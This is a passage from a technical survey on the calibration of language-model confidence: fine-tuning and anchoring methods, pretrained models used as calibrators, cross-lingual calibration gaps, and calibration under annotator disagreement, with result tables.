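| Penalty on distance | 91.09 | 78.35 | 89.95 | 85.28 | 84.15 | 42.73 |
| Mixout | 90.70 | 78.82 | 89.77 | 83.69 | 83.17 | 45.15 |
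| Joint training, task text | 91.95 | 79.85 | 90.42 | 86.67 | 84.49 | 43.75 |
| Joint training, Wikipedia and teacher | 91.74 | 79.36 | 90.50 | 86.50 | 83.51 | 44.78 |
| The same with 1–5% label smoothing | 91.78 | 80.00 | 90.42 | 86.38 | 83.61 | 44.08 |

The largest gain is on TwitterPPDB, where joint training with Wikipedia cut ECE from 10.09 points to 1.27 with almost no loss of accuracy. Neither temperature scaling nor label smoothing had brought Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa below 7.8 points on those tweets. Joint training on the Quora questions instead of Wikipedia left ECE at 6.49 points, so most of the gain depends on the Wikipedia text. The teacher matters less, since ECE without it was 2.86 points.

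On HellaSWAG, joint training alone removed less than half of the calibration error, and adding label smoothing brought ECE down to 1.62 points. Label smoothing alone did nearly as well there, but it raised ECE on SWAG to 8.81, while the combination kept it at 1.20. Part of the combination's advantage probably comes from its milder smoothing.

Ordinary fine-tuning left little in-domain calibration error. Joint training on task text reduced it to between 0.57 and 0.91 points, about the same as temperature scaling had achieved for Desai and Durrett's RoBERTa (0.76 to 0.88). Temperature scaling had also come close on MNLI, with an error of 1.46 points. Joint training takes 1.5 to 2 times as long as ordinary fine-tuning, so a user would gain little from it on these four datasets.

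The frozen models were two to four times as badly calibrated as the ordinary one on SWAG, and adapters made HellaSWAG worse as well.

He et al. used labelled validation examples from both the in-domain and the out-of-domain source to choose the settings for joint training. Desai and Durrett fitted their temperatures on in-domain examples only, so the comparison on tweets gives joint training an advantage.

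### A pretrained model as a guide to its successor

RoBERTa cannot classify anything until someone adds and trains a new layer, so it has no pretrained confidence about entailment or paraphrase to preserve. Large text-generating models can answer questions straight after pretraining, so their calibration can be compared before and after post-training, which uses example answers, human preferences and rewards to turn them into assistants. The pretrained version is usually better calibrated. According to *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), this holds whatever chat format the questions use.

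Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, use the pretrained version of a model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version without labels. They have both versions answer the same multiple-choice questions, then look for the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities closest to the pretrained model's.

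Matching them on every question would overcorrect. If a calibrated pretrained model is right 60% of the time and its successor 70%, copying the first model's confidences makes the second 10 points underconfident. The trouble comes from questions on which the two disagree, because there the pretrained model's confidence describes a different answer. Suppose the post-trained model picks option B, with a logit of 4 against 0 for each of the other three options, while the pretrained model gives B only 10%. Even an infinite temperature can lower the confidence in B only to 25%, so this question pushes the temperature up without limit. Luo and colleagues therefore fit it only on questions where both models choose the same answer:

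$$\tau^* = \arg\min_{\tau > 0} \sum_{x:\ \text{same answer}} D_{\text{KL}}\bigl(p_{\text{pre}}(x) \,\|\, \text{softmax}(z_{\text{post}}(x)/\tau)\bigr)$$

On MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, the method, called DACA, reduced the average ECE of Gemma-3-12B-Instruct from 23.7 points to 8.6, and that of Llama-3-70B-Instruct from 12.9 to 7.8. Ordinary temperature scaling, with a small labelled set for each subject, reached 9.7 and 8.4. Some of the remaining error is probably noise, since ECE was measured separately in each subject and some subjects have only about a hundred questions.

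On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance-exam questions, DACA cut GPT-4o's ECE from 21.2 points to 7.0. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's pretrained version, so Luo and colleagues used Google's pretrained Gemma-3-12B instead. Using pretrained models from two other companies gave ECEs of 7.8 and 8.0. Luo and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B after each stage of post-training. Without DACA, its ECE was 14.9 points after training on example answers, 25.1 after further training on preferences, and 25.2 after a final stage of reinforcement learning. DACA reduced all three to between 4.6 and 6.0.

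DACA can discard a lot of data. In *SupportCal*, Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that the pretrained and post-trained versions of a model disagreed on a median of 28.9% of questions in MedMCQA and 46.7% in MathQA, a set of maths problems. They weight each disputed question by how much support the post-trained version's answer has from the pretrained version and from other pretrained models. This lowered average ECE from DACA's 6.65 points to 5.07 over 12 models on MedMCQA, and from 7.79 to 5.70 over seven models on MathQA.

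For questions without a list of options, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the assistant's answer to the pretrained version of the model and uses the average probability it gives the answer's tokens as the confidence score. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, this cut ECE from 17.3 points to 3.1 on TriviaQA (trivia questions), but ECE on SQuAD (reading-comprehension questions) was still 29.6, down from 52.6.

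The approach failed on models that reason at length before answering. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, tested it on five Qwen3 models and five question sets. When the pretrained version scored the whole response, it gave right answers more confidence than wrong ones in only 34% to 43% of comparisons, which is worse than chance. When it scored only the final answer, the result was about chance. They suggest that long chains of reasoning are unfamiliar text for the pretrained model, so its probabilities no longer reflect whether an answer is right.

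### Anchoring a model to its early uncertainty

Xie and colleagues' experiments of October 2026 build the same idea into fine-tuning. ECE is lowest early on, so Xie and colleagues save a copy of the model at that stage and use it as an anchor for the rest of training. For Llama3-8B, the anchor is the pretrained model itself or a copy after 5 to 15 training steps. Their loss has three parts:

$$\text{cross-entropy} \;+\; \alpha\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{early}} \,\|\, p) \;+\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(q_{\text{early}} \,\|\, p)$$

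The second term keeps the current probabilities *p* close to the anchor's probabilities for the same question. For the third term, the method averages the anchor's internal representations of each label's training examples, giving more weight to examples that were easy for the anchor. It then turns each example's similarity to these averages into a second set of probabilities, *q*.

The loss is in effect label smoothing, with the amount of smoothing varying by question. Suppose α and β are both 0.2 and the two anchor terms give equal probabilities. If the anchor probability of the correct answer is 95%, the loss is lowest when the model's confidence in that answer is 99%. If the anchor probability is 50%, the loss is lowest at 86%. Ordinary label smoothing would use the same target for both questions.

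In the test of distribution shift, Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B on 2,251 school science questions from ARC-Easy. They then tested it on harder questions of the same kind (ARC-Challenge), other science questions (SciQ) and everyday reasoning (CommonsenseQA). The results are averages over three runs:

| Test questions | ECE, ordinary fine-tuning | ECE, label smoothing | ECE, early anchor | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, early anchor |
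|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (in-domain) | 6.54 | 3.83 | 1.67 | 92.81 | 92.72 |
| ARC-Challenge | 18.25 | 18.69 | 9.25 | 79.81 | 77.59 |
| SciQ | 6.72 | 4.98 | 2.50 | 92.43 | 92.17 |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.42 | 21.82 | 12.48 | 72.07 | 73.11 |

The anchor cut the error by about half or more on each new set, though errors of 9 and 12 points are still large. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge also fell by about 2 points. Some of the benefit may come from having any anchor at all. When the model was trained on ARC-Challenge itself, an anchor saved late in fine-tuning cut ECE from 17.24 points to 9.71, and one saved early cut it to 3.60. The late anchor did not help on ARC-Easy.

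### One explanation or several

In most of these experiments, using a model's earlier state as a guide improved its calibration. It did not work for the Qwen3 reasoning models, and freezing the pretrained weights made calibration worse on SWAG. The successes do not show that the models became overconfident by forgetting their pretraining, because Xie and colleagues had similar success with ResNet-50, an image network that they trained from scratch. Its ECE was lowest around the 60th of 200 passes through the training data, and an anchor from that point reduced its final ECE on CIFAR-100 from 9.19 points to 1.28. Repeated training on the same examples is enough to explain this result, since it drives confidence up after accuracy has levelled off.

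Repetition is a weaker explanation than forgetting for RoBERTa's calibration error on tweets. After three passes over QQP, RoBERTa's ECE was 10 points on tweets but only 2.44 on Quora questions, so the repeated passes had not made it very overconfident in-domain. The best evidence for forgetting is that joint training with Wikipedia removed most of the error on tweets.

Other results from the same experiments fit less well. The pretrained RoBERTa had its highest masked-word error on tweets, so joint training did not have an especially good model of uncertainty to preserve there. Models trained jointly on task text still represented Wikipedia passages distinctly, as the pretrained model did, but remained highly confident about them, so preserving those features was not enough to lower their confidence. He et al. also quote results for Park and Caragea's variant of MixUp, which is not designed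 to preserve what pretraining learned. Its ECE was 3.96 points on tweets and 1.86 on HellaSWAG.

The training objective is another possible explanation for overconfidence in text-generating models. Training on preferences or rewards generally does not minimise a proper loss, so it can make a model overconfident even without forgetting. The 10-point jump after Llama-3.1-8B was trained on preferences fits this explanation. DACA's success with GPT-4o does not require forgetting either, because a pretrained model from another company cannot restore knowledge that GPT-4o lost. It can only supply a better estimate of how hard the questions are. *Towards Objective Fine-tuning* (2025) reports that large models become overconfident when fine-tuning data matches their existing knowledge, while new knowledge helps their calibration. If forgetting were the main cause, familiar data should do the least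 harm.

Forgetting is thus a plausible cause of RoBERTa's overconfidence on unfamiliar text, but the evidence does not support it as a cause shared by encoders and assistants. Two experiments could count against it even for RoBERTa. The first would replace the masked-word task with a simple penalty on confident labels for Wikipedia passages, tuned on the same validation data as joint training. If ECE on tweets also fell to about 1 point, the gain would not depend on preserving what RoBERTa had learned. The second would replace the pretrained teacher with an equally well calibrated model trained on different text. If that worked just as well, the gain would come from the teacher's calibration rather than from preserving what RoBERTa had learned.

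## Moving the task to another language

The tweets in TwitterPPDB differ from Quora questions in topic, style and perhaps what counts as a paraphrase, so calibration error on the tweets is hard to trace to one cause. Translating a test set changes only the language and keeps the task, the possible labels and the content the same.

Testing calibration in another language requires a multilingual model. Multilingual BERT (mBERT) and XLM-RoBERTa (XLM-R) each learned to predict masked words in text from about 100 languages, using a single network and vocabulary. Both tend to represent sentences with the same meaning similarly across languages, so a classifier trained on English also works in other languages, though usually less accurately. In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, researchers fine-tune the model only on labelled English examples, then use it in other languages.

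The best-known test set for cross-lingual transfer is *XNLI* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2018), built because collecting training data in every language is unrealistic. Professional translators put its English inference pairs into 14 other languages, including German, Thai, Urdu and Swahili. Models are usually trained on the English pairs of MNLI. *Massively Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer and Beyond* (2018) gives the size of XNLI as 2,500 development and 5,000 test pairs, and notes that results in different languages are directly comparable because the pairs are translations.

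### Calibration in English and elsewhere

Ahuja, Sitaram and colleagues (2022), in *On the Calibration of Massively Multilingual Language Models*, fine-tuned the base-size mBERT and the large XLM-R on English examples of four tasks. Besides XNLI, they used XCOPA (which of two events is the cause or effect of a third), MARC (how many stars an Amazon reviewer gave) and PAWS-X (whether two similarly worded sentences are paraphrases). For XNLI they used 40,000 training pairs, about a tenth of MNLI. They computed ECE with 10 bins:

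| Task | Model | English | Mean of other languages | Worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI | XLM-R | 7.32 | 13.34 | 19.07 (Swahili) |
| | mBERT | 5.44 | 12.34 | 45.15 (Thai) |
| XCOPA | XLM-R | 14.54 | 20.07 | 29.33 (Swahili) |
| | mBERT | 23.40 | 23.51 | 29.02 (Swahili) |
| MARC | XLM-R | 7.15 | 9.65 | 13.45 (Chinese) |
| | mBERT | 9.38 | 11.11 | 17.33 (Japanese) |
| PAWS-X | XLM-R | 1.93 | 4.28 | 5.88 (Japanese) |
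| | mBERT | 3.57 | 10.32 | 15.65 (Korean) |

Average calibration was worse outside English in every row, though the difference was negligible for mBERT on XCOPA, where the model was badly overconfident in English too and got only 54.5% of the two-way questions right in the other languages. Thai accounts for much of mBERT's average on XNLI; the mean over the other 13 languages is about 9.8 points.

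Swahili was the worst language for XLM-R on both tasks that include it. MARC and PAWS-X cover only languages with a lot of written text, and there the worst results came from Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Ahuja and colleagues therefore compared each language's ECE with three properties: the logarithm of the amount of pretraining text, the similarity of its syntax to English, and the overlap between its vocabulary of word pieces and the English one. The overlap is

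$$\frac{|V_{\text{English}} \cap V_{\text{other}}|}{|V_{\text{English}} \cup V_{\text{other}}|},$$

the share of all word pieces used in either language that occur in both. For XLM-R on XNLI, the correlations with ECE were −0.80 for text, −0.88 for syntax and −0.85 for overlap, so calibration was worst in languages with little pretraining text and little resemblance to English. For mBERT they were only about −0.4, but rose to between −0.78 and −0.88 in size once Thai was left out.

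These correlations do not show which property matters, because German and Spanish resemble English and also have a lot of text on the web, while Swahili has neither advantage. On MARC, the correlations for XLM-R were only −0.27 to −0.46, which could easily be due to chance with five languages besides English.

### Accuracy falls faster than confidence

A second study from the same year gives results for each language. Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2022), in *Calibrating Zero-shot Cross-lingual (Un-)structured Predictions*, fine-tuned three multilingual models on all of MNLI and tested them on XNLI in English and seven other languages. They measured ECE with 100 bins, before and after temperature scaling with a temperature fitted on English:

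| Language | XLM-R large: accuracy | ECE | ECE, English temperature | mBERT: accuracy | ECE | ECE, English temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 87.86 | 6.55 | 4.52 | 81.90 | 10.90 | 3.20 |
| Spanish | 83.51 | 9.60 | 3.74 | 73.73 | 16.68 | 6.18 |
| French | 82.44 | 11.19 | 4.22 | 73.61 | 17.29 | 7.05 |
| German | 81.80 | 10.44 | 3.81 | 70.24 | 18.51 | 7.53 |
| Russian | 79.12 | 12.54 | 4.73 | 67.03 | 22.75 | 11.36 |
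| Chinese | 78.36 | 11.92 | 4.62 | 68.84 | 20.40 | 9.02 |
| Arabic | 77.94 | 12.73 | 4.14 | 64.21 | 22.82 | 10.66 |
| Hindi | 75.71 | 14.66 | 5.59 | 59.42 | 27.82 | 15.74 |

If the models were overconfident at every confidence level, their mean confidence fell in other languages, but by much less than their accuracy did. XLM-R's would have fallen by 2.7 points, from 94.4% in English to an average of 91.7% in the other languages, while its accuracy fell by 8 points. For mBERT in Hindi, confidence would have fallen by less than 6 points, while accuracy fell by 22.5.

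Jiang and colleagues found that calibration error generally grew with a language's distance from English, measured by how hard speakers of one language find it to learn the other. But the ranking of languages by calibration error also depends on the task. When the large XLM-R tagged parts of speech, its ECE was 18.6 points in Chinese and 13.4 in Hindi.

The larger model was better calibrated here, as Dan and Roth also found when they moved BERT from SNLI to MNLI. In Hindi, XLM-R base had an ECE of 22.7 points, 8 more than XLM-R large, and was 7 points less accurate.

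### Corrections with and without labels in the target language

Ahuja and colleagues tried temperature scaling and label smoothing with English data only. They then repeated the corrections with up to 2,500 labelled examples in each target language, which they used either to fit a temperature or to fine-tune the model further. These are the ECEs on XNLI outside English:

| Correction | XLM-R: mean | XLM-R: worst language | mBERT: mean | mBERT: worst language |
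|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.34 | 19.07 | 12.34 | 45.15 |
| *English labels only* | | | | |
| Temperature scaling | 6.74 | 11.81 | 6.29 | 37.25 |
| Label smoothing | 6.93 | 12.10 | 10.42 | 38.36 |
| Both | 4.89 | 9.35 | 6.70 | 30.51 |
| *With target-language labels* | | | | |
| Temperature scaling | 5.41 | 9.70 | 4.77 | 29.82 |
| Temperature scaling and label smoothing | 4.05 | 4.64 | 4.69 | 23.23 |
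| Further fine-tuning | 7.67 | 9.23 | 3.14 | 4.28 |
| Further fine-tuning and label smoothing | 4.36 | 5.73 | 2.55 | 4.26 |

A temperature fitted on English data removed about half of the average calibration error without reducing accuracy. This was better than Desai and Durrett's result on TwitterPPDB or HellaSWAG, partly because the multilingual models were already overconfident in English and so needed a substantial correction there. On PAWS-X, where XLM-R was well calibrated in English, combining the two methods raised its English ECE from 1.93 points to 6.30 and its average ECE in the other languages from 4.28 to 4.44.

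The correction is less even across languages than the averages suggest. With both English-based methods, XLM-R still had an ECE of 9.35 points in its worst language. Fitting the temperature in the target language instead cut that to 4.64.

Further fine-tuning was the only method that worked for mBERT's worst language. It also made the models more accurate, raising XLM-R from 74.9% to 79.4% on XNLI and mBERT from 56.7% to 60.6%. But XCOPA has only 100 development examples per language, and fine-tuning on those reduced XLM-R's accuracy from 74.3% to 67.2%. Ahuja and colleagues recommend further fine-tuning with label smoothing when there is enough data. Otherwise, they recommend fitting a temperature to a label-smoothed model, because a single number is harder to overfit than a whole network. On XNLI, 500 examples were enough to fit the temperature.

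Some of the fitted temperatures were probably not optimal. On XCOPA, mBERT still had an average ECE of 20 points after temperature scaling with target-language labels. A very high temperature would have brought every confidence close to 50%, which, with an accuracy of 54.5%, would have left an ECE of about 5 points. The fitting procedure may have stopped too early, in which case the results understate how much a temperature fitted on the target language can reduce calibration error.

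### Why English labels are not enough

The right temperature for Hindi depends on how much accuracy the model loses when it moves from English to Hindi. An English development set cannot measure that loss. Unlabelled Hindi text can be used to measure only the model's confidence, which falls less than its accuracy does. A labelled Hindi sample measures the loss directly.

If this explanation is right, an English temperature should work well wherever the model is about as accurate as in English. Jiang and colleagues' experiments with smaller training sets allow a check. These are the results for the base version of XLM-R on XNLI, with both ECEs measured after scaling with the English temperature:

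| English training pairs | Accuracy, English | Accuracy, Hindi | ECE, English | ECE, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 60.1 | 53.5 | 4.2 | 7.1 |
| All | 84.0 | 68.5 | 4.0 | 11.7 |

With 100 training pairs, the model had learned almost nothing and was equally bad in both languages. Its uncorrected ECE was about 57 points in each, and the English temperature corrected both. As the model got better at the task, it improved more in English than in Hindi, and the English temperature worked less and less well for Hindi. The model that was most accurate in Hindi therefore had the highest corrected ECE there.

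Recent work on text-generating models fits this pattern. *Shared Doubt* (2026) tests a probe that estimates a model's confidence from its internal representations on languages the probe was not trained on. How well the probe's calibration carried over depended on how close the model's accuracy in the new language was to its accuracy in the training language.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Much larger models still show the gap. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) gives LLaMA3's average ECE as 4.6 points in English and 23.1 in other languages. In the largest test of fine-tuned classifiers, *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (2026), Du, Nguyen and colleagues tested 25 models with 26 to 57 billion parameters on matched questions in 14 languages. The models' developers had fine-tuned them to return a probability for each possible answer.

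In English, the models' mean confidence was 0.4 points above their accuracy. In the other 13 languages, accuracy was 3.5 points lower on average and confidence 1.8 points lower. The two drops differed most on XNLI, where accuracy fell by 9.8 points and confidence by 4.0. Accuracy fell most in Tamil and Swahili, by 7 to 8 points, and least in Malay, by 1.6. The drop also depended heavily on the pretrained model. In Tamil, the eight classifiers built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy, while the other 17 lost at most 5.7.

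Du and colleagues also varied the number of labelled examples used to fit a temperature for each language. The table gives the average ECE over the 13 languages:

| Temperature fitted on | All 25 models | 13 models built on Gemma 4 | 8 models built on Qwen3.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4.10 | 3.97 | 4.57 |
| 500 English examples | 3.84 | 3.02 | 3.07 |
| 50 examples in the language | 4.14 | 3.67 | 3.71 |
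| 100 examples | 3.53 | 3.04 | 3.08 |
| 200 examples | 3.17 | 2.69 | 2.67 |
| 500 examples | 2.92 | 2.44 | 2.41 |

In the two large families, 100 examples in the target language worked as well as 500 in English. Fifty were too few to help much, because the average overconfidence to be corrected was only 2.7 points, and a model that is right 85% of the time could easily get 80% or 90% of a sample of 50 right. Even a small sample should help with errors as large as the 10 to 20 points that Jiang and colleagues found for mBERT.

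The average over all 25 models looks worse because of two models built on Qwen3.5. The temperature fitted on English data raised their ECE from 4.8 to 13.6 points, and no single temperature gave a lower ECE than using no temperature scaling.

The effect of language also depends on the task. In *XDecideBench*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) set confidence thresholds on English data so that 5% of the accepted answers would be wrong. On XNLI, the same thresholds gave error rates of 7.8% to 12.4% in German and French, and higher rates in languages with less text on the web. On MASSIVE, where models sort requests to a voice assistant into 60 types, error rates mostly stayed near 5%, but fewer answers cleared the threshold. One commercial model, Jev, cleared it on 47% of the English requests and 11% of the Swahili ones. Its confidence fell along with its accuracy, so its accepted answers did not become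 less reliable.

Fadli, Rusdah and colleagues (2026), in *Does System One Transfer?*, found the same with Jev on sentiment and emotion in Indonesian regional languages such as Buginese and Javanese. They had predicted that its ECE would be higher in these languages than in Indonesian. It was 2 to 4 points lower on the two sentiment datasets, and the difference on emotion was indistinguishable from zero. But Jev's confidence got worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on all three datasets, and fitting a separate temperature for each language would do little to fix this.

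Du and colleagues' results also raise doubts about whether XNLI isolates the effect of changing language. They had a language model translate the same English pairs into ten of the languages and compared the results with the human translations. Accuracy was 91.2% in English, 87.1% on the machine translations and 81.2% on the human ones, so more than half of the apparent loss from changing language disappeared with machine translation. In Arabic, the models' overconfidence fell from 5.8 points to 0.6. Du and colleagues suggest that machine translations are easier because they stay closer to the English wording. Human translators may also have changed the relation between some sentences so that the original English label no longer fits, in which case some of the models' confident mistakes on XNLI are errors in the labels.

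## What a low calibration error can hide: disputed labels and superficial cues

People disagree about the labels for many of the original English inference pairs, so translation is not the only source of doubtful labels. Researchers who measure calibration usually count an answer as right if it matches the label that most annotators chose, however narrow the majority. They count it as right even if the model based it on a single word that happens to occur often with that label in one dataset.

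### A hundred judgements per pair

In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) built ChaosNLI to measure the disagreement. They collected 100 new judgements for each of 1,514 pairs from SNLI and 1,599 from MNLI on which only three of the five original annotators had agreed. They also collected 100 judgements for each of 1,532 short stories from a third dataset, in which people choose the more likely of two explanations for an ending.

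Careless workers would also produce disagreement, so Nie and colleagues first found items on which over 95% of 50 people agreed and used them as checks. About 40% of the applicants for the inference pairs failed an entry test of five such items. One in ten of the later items was a hidden check, and the researchers blocked anyone who scored below 75% on these checks. The remaining workers' accuracy levelled off at around 92%.

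The new majority differed from the old label on 25% of the SNLI pairs and 32% of the MNLI pairs. For example, three of the original five annotators thought a woman sitting on a bench wearing headphones must be listening to music, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose neutral. Other pairs divided the new annotators, who split 50 to 50 on whether someone gliding with a huge parachute is "falling to safety", and 35 to 31 to 34 across the three labels on whether a woman crafting a design on a loom is sewing. When a second group of 100 people judged a sample of the MNLI pairs, their majority matched the first group's on only 86% of them.

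Nie and colleagues also tested nine models, including BERT and RoBERTa, after training them on SNLI and MNLI together. Accuracy fell from about 90% on the pairs where annotators agreed most to about 50% on those where they agreed least. On the MNLI pairs, giving every label the same probability matched the spread of human judgements slightly better than any of the models' probabilities did.

### Why the choice of label matters

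Suppose that on each of a thousand pairs, 50% of people choose entailment, 40% neutral and 10% contradiction. One classifier outputs exactly those probabilities, and another gives entailment 100%. Both predict entailment every time, but their calibration errors depend on what counts as the right label:

| Confidence in entailment | ECE against the majority label | ECE against one randomly drawn judgement |
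|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 points | 0 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 points |

The first classifier always predicts the majority label, so scoring it against that label makes it look 50 points underconfident. Its confidence is accurate when it is scored against a random person's judgement, which it matches half the time.

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue from cases like this that ECE is unsuitable for disputed data. Any classifier that predicts the human distribution exactly, they say, should count as perfectly calibrated. To test ECE against this requirement, they fine-tuned RoBERTa on SNLI with Desai and Durrett's procedure and ran it on ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs. They compared it with an "oracle" that simply outputs the share of the 100 people who chose each label:

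| Measure | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with temperature scaling | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy against the majority (%) | 74 | 74 | 100 |
| ECE against the majority (points) | 14 | 3 | 25 |
| Pairs with all labels in the human order (%) | 62 | 62 | 100 |
| Mean difference in entropy | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Mean distance from the human distribution | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0 |

By ECE, the oracle is the worst calibrated of the three. The last three rows are measures that Baan and colleagues propose instead. The first checks whether the model ranks the labels as people do. The second compares how spread out the two sets of probabilities are, using entropy. The third, DistCE, is the strictest:

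$$\text{DistCE}(x) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k \bigl| f_k(x) - \pi_k(x) \bigr|$$

Here *f*_k is the model's probability for label *k* and π_k is the share of people who chose it. A model that gives 90%, 8% and 2% on a pair where people split 50%, 40% and 10% has a DistCE of 0.40.

Temperature scaling removed most of RoBERTa's ECE but little of its distance from the human distribution. It left fewer pairs with very large errors, but also fewer with almost none. Baan and colleagues used a temperature of 2, which lowers a confidence of 99% to 88% if the other two labels share the rest equally. This makes the model worse on pairs that everyone agrees on. They chose the temperature using the test pairs, so the ECE of 3 points is a best case.

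DistCE, however, needs many judgements per pair. With only one, it equals 1 minus the probability the classifier assigned to the label that person chose. On the 50–40–10 pairs, the classifier that outputs the human distribution would then average 0.58, and the one that gives entailment 100% would do better, at 0.50. DistCE would therefore reward overconfidence on an ordinary dataset. Baan and colleagues acknowledge that most datasets lack enough judgements, and that a single distribution can hide groups of people who consistently disagree.

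### What confidence should mean

If a model assigns a probability of one third to each of three labels, it may be predicting that people will split evenly, or the probabilities may reflect uncertainty about how people will label the example. Baan, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Predictive Probabilities*, point out that researchers read the same probabilities both ways. They recommend using the probabilities to represent how people's judgements vary, and a separate method, such as a second model trained to predict errors, to estimate whether to trust those probabilities. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025), an introduction to the subject, warns against calibrating to a majority label when people disagree a lot.

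There is still a good case for keeping ECE. The 2022 objection relies on the claim that the usual definition of calibration assumes one correct label per input, but Guo and colleagues define the label as a random variable, so the same input can have different labels each time it occurs. If the label is the judgement of a randomly chosen person, the oracle is perfectly calibrated, and the problem arises from using the majority vote instead.

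ECE against the majority label is also the right measure for some uses. If a panel will settle each case by vote and a user wants to predict the outcome, 50% confidence in a label that always wins is too low. A user who wants to predict whether the next reader will agree with the label needs ECE against randomly chosen individual judgements instead.

Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, kept ECE and changed the labels. They fine-tuned two models on MNLI, used half of ChaosNLI's 3,113 inference pairs to fit corrections, and tested on the other half. They measured ECE against randomly drawn judgements, averaged over 100 draws:

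| Temperature fitted on | RoBERTa-large | DeBERTa-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 27.8 | 36.0 |
| Majority labels | 10.6 | 11.6 |
| Full human distributions | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| One random judgement per pair | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Smoothed majority labels | 4.2 | 2.7 |

A single judgement per pair worked as well as a hundred, because cross-entropy averaged over many random judgements leads to the same temperature as the full distributions. A dataset with one unfiltered judgement per item can therefore be better for fitting the temperature than one with majority labels. A more flexible correction fitted on majority labels did slightly worse than temperature scaling, with an ECE of 11.6 points for RoBERTa-large, so the problem was the labels rather than the simplicity of temperature scaling.

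The method in the last row needs no individual judgements. Tao and colleagues smooth the majority labels by the average gap between the model's probability for those labels and 100%. This gap doesn't necessarily match how much people disagree, but using it moved the temperature in the right direction on both models.

They also showed in a simulation how correcting one kind of ECE can worsen the other. They generated three clusters of points, with clear labels in two and a 70–30 split in the third, and trained a small network on the majority labels. Temperature scaling reduced ECE against the majority from 3.3 points to 1.1 but raised ECE against random judgements from 6.3 to 9.6. The majority label was always the same in the disputed cluster, so the fitted temperature was below 1 and made the network more confident there.

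Even with random judgements, giving every pair the same confidence, equal to the average rate of agreement, would still bring ECE close to zero. It would not distinguish the disputed pair about the woman at the loom from a pair that everyone judges alike. For RoBERTa-large, fitting the temperature on human distributions instead of majority labels removed more than two thirds of the remaining ECE, but lowered a Brier score over all three labels only from 0.537 to 0.520.

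Desai and Durrett found that RoBERTa's in-domain ECE on SNLI was only 1.93 points, but an oracle's could be about 9. The disputed pairs make up about 15% of SNLI's development set, and the oracle's ECE of 25 points on them implies that an average of 75% of people chose the most common label. In a pilot, Nie and colleagues collected 50 judgements for each of 100 pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed, and the average spread was about that of a 94-to-6 split. If 94% of people choose the most common label on all the less disputed pairs, an oracle's mean confidence over the whole set would be about 91%, so it would look about 9 points underconfident against majority labels.

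RoBERTa's confidence on SNLI thus matches how often it agrees with the majority label. Its mean confidence was also about 91%, but it sometimes predicts a label that few annotators chose, so it would probably be a few points overconfident if scored against the label of a randomly chosen annotator.

### Predicting how people will split

Models can also learn directly how annotators' judgements vary. In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025) report a competition in which 15 teams predicted how annotators would divide. Two of its four datasets resemble Desai and Durrett's tasks. One has 500 inference pairs from MNLI and the other has 500 question pairs from Quora, each set judged by the same four people.

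A fine-tuned BERT system did best on the inference pairs, with an average distance of 0.23 from the human distribution, compared with 0.38 and 0.45 for the two leading large language models and 0.68 for random guesses. On the Quora pairs, where people rated similarity from −5 to 5, the three systems were statistically tied, with average errors of 0.98 points for the BERT system and 1.12 and 1.20 for the large models. The BERT system's team trained it on each person's judgements separately, and the test used the same four people, so the result does not show that it could predict how other people's judgements would vary. On the competition's larger datasets, which covered irony and sarcasm, a large language model ranked first.

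Polling many large models is a poor substitute for polling many people. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) had 32 language models label ChaosNLI pairs. The distribution of the models' votes was about as close to the human distribution as the votes of 2.3 randomly chosen people on the MNLI pairs and 3.8 on the SNLI pairs. Adding more models helps little because they tend to depart from human opinion in the same direction. Li and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar models would be equivalent to only 2.4 people on the MNLI pairs and 4.0 on the SNLI pairs.

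Chen, Hull and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested seven reasoning models on ChaosNLI and found that their probabilities usually moved closer to the human distribution when they reasoned before answering. They then gave each model the reasoning that other models had written. On the MNLI pairs, the reasoning text accounted for 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in distance from the human distribution, which depended mostly on which model was answering. The reasoning text therefore determines which label comes first but has little influence on how the model divides the remaining probability.

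In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested how well models predict disagreement about hate speech, emotion and preferences between chatbot answers. They compared ordinary assistants to models built on the same base models but trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On the items that divided people most, the reinforcement-learning models came closer to the human split in only 18% of comparisons. Asking the ordinary assistants to reason step by step improved their predictions in 70%. The difference is probably because training on problems with one correct answer teaches a model to settle on one.

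### Detecting reliance on superficial cues

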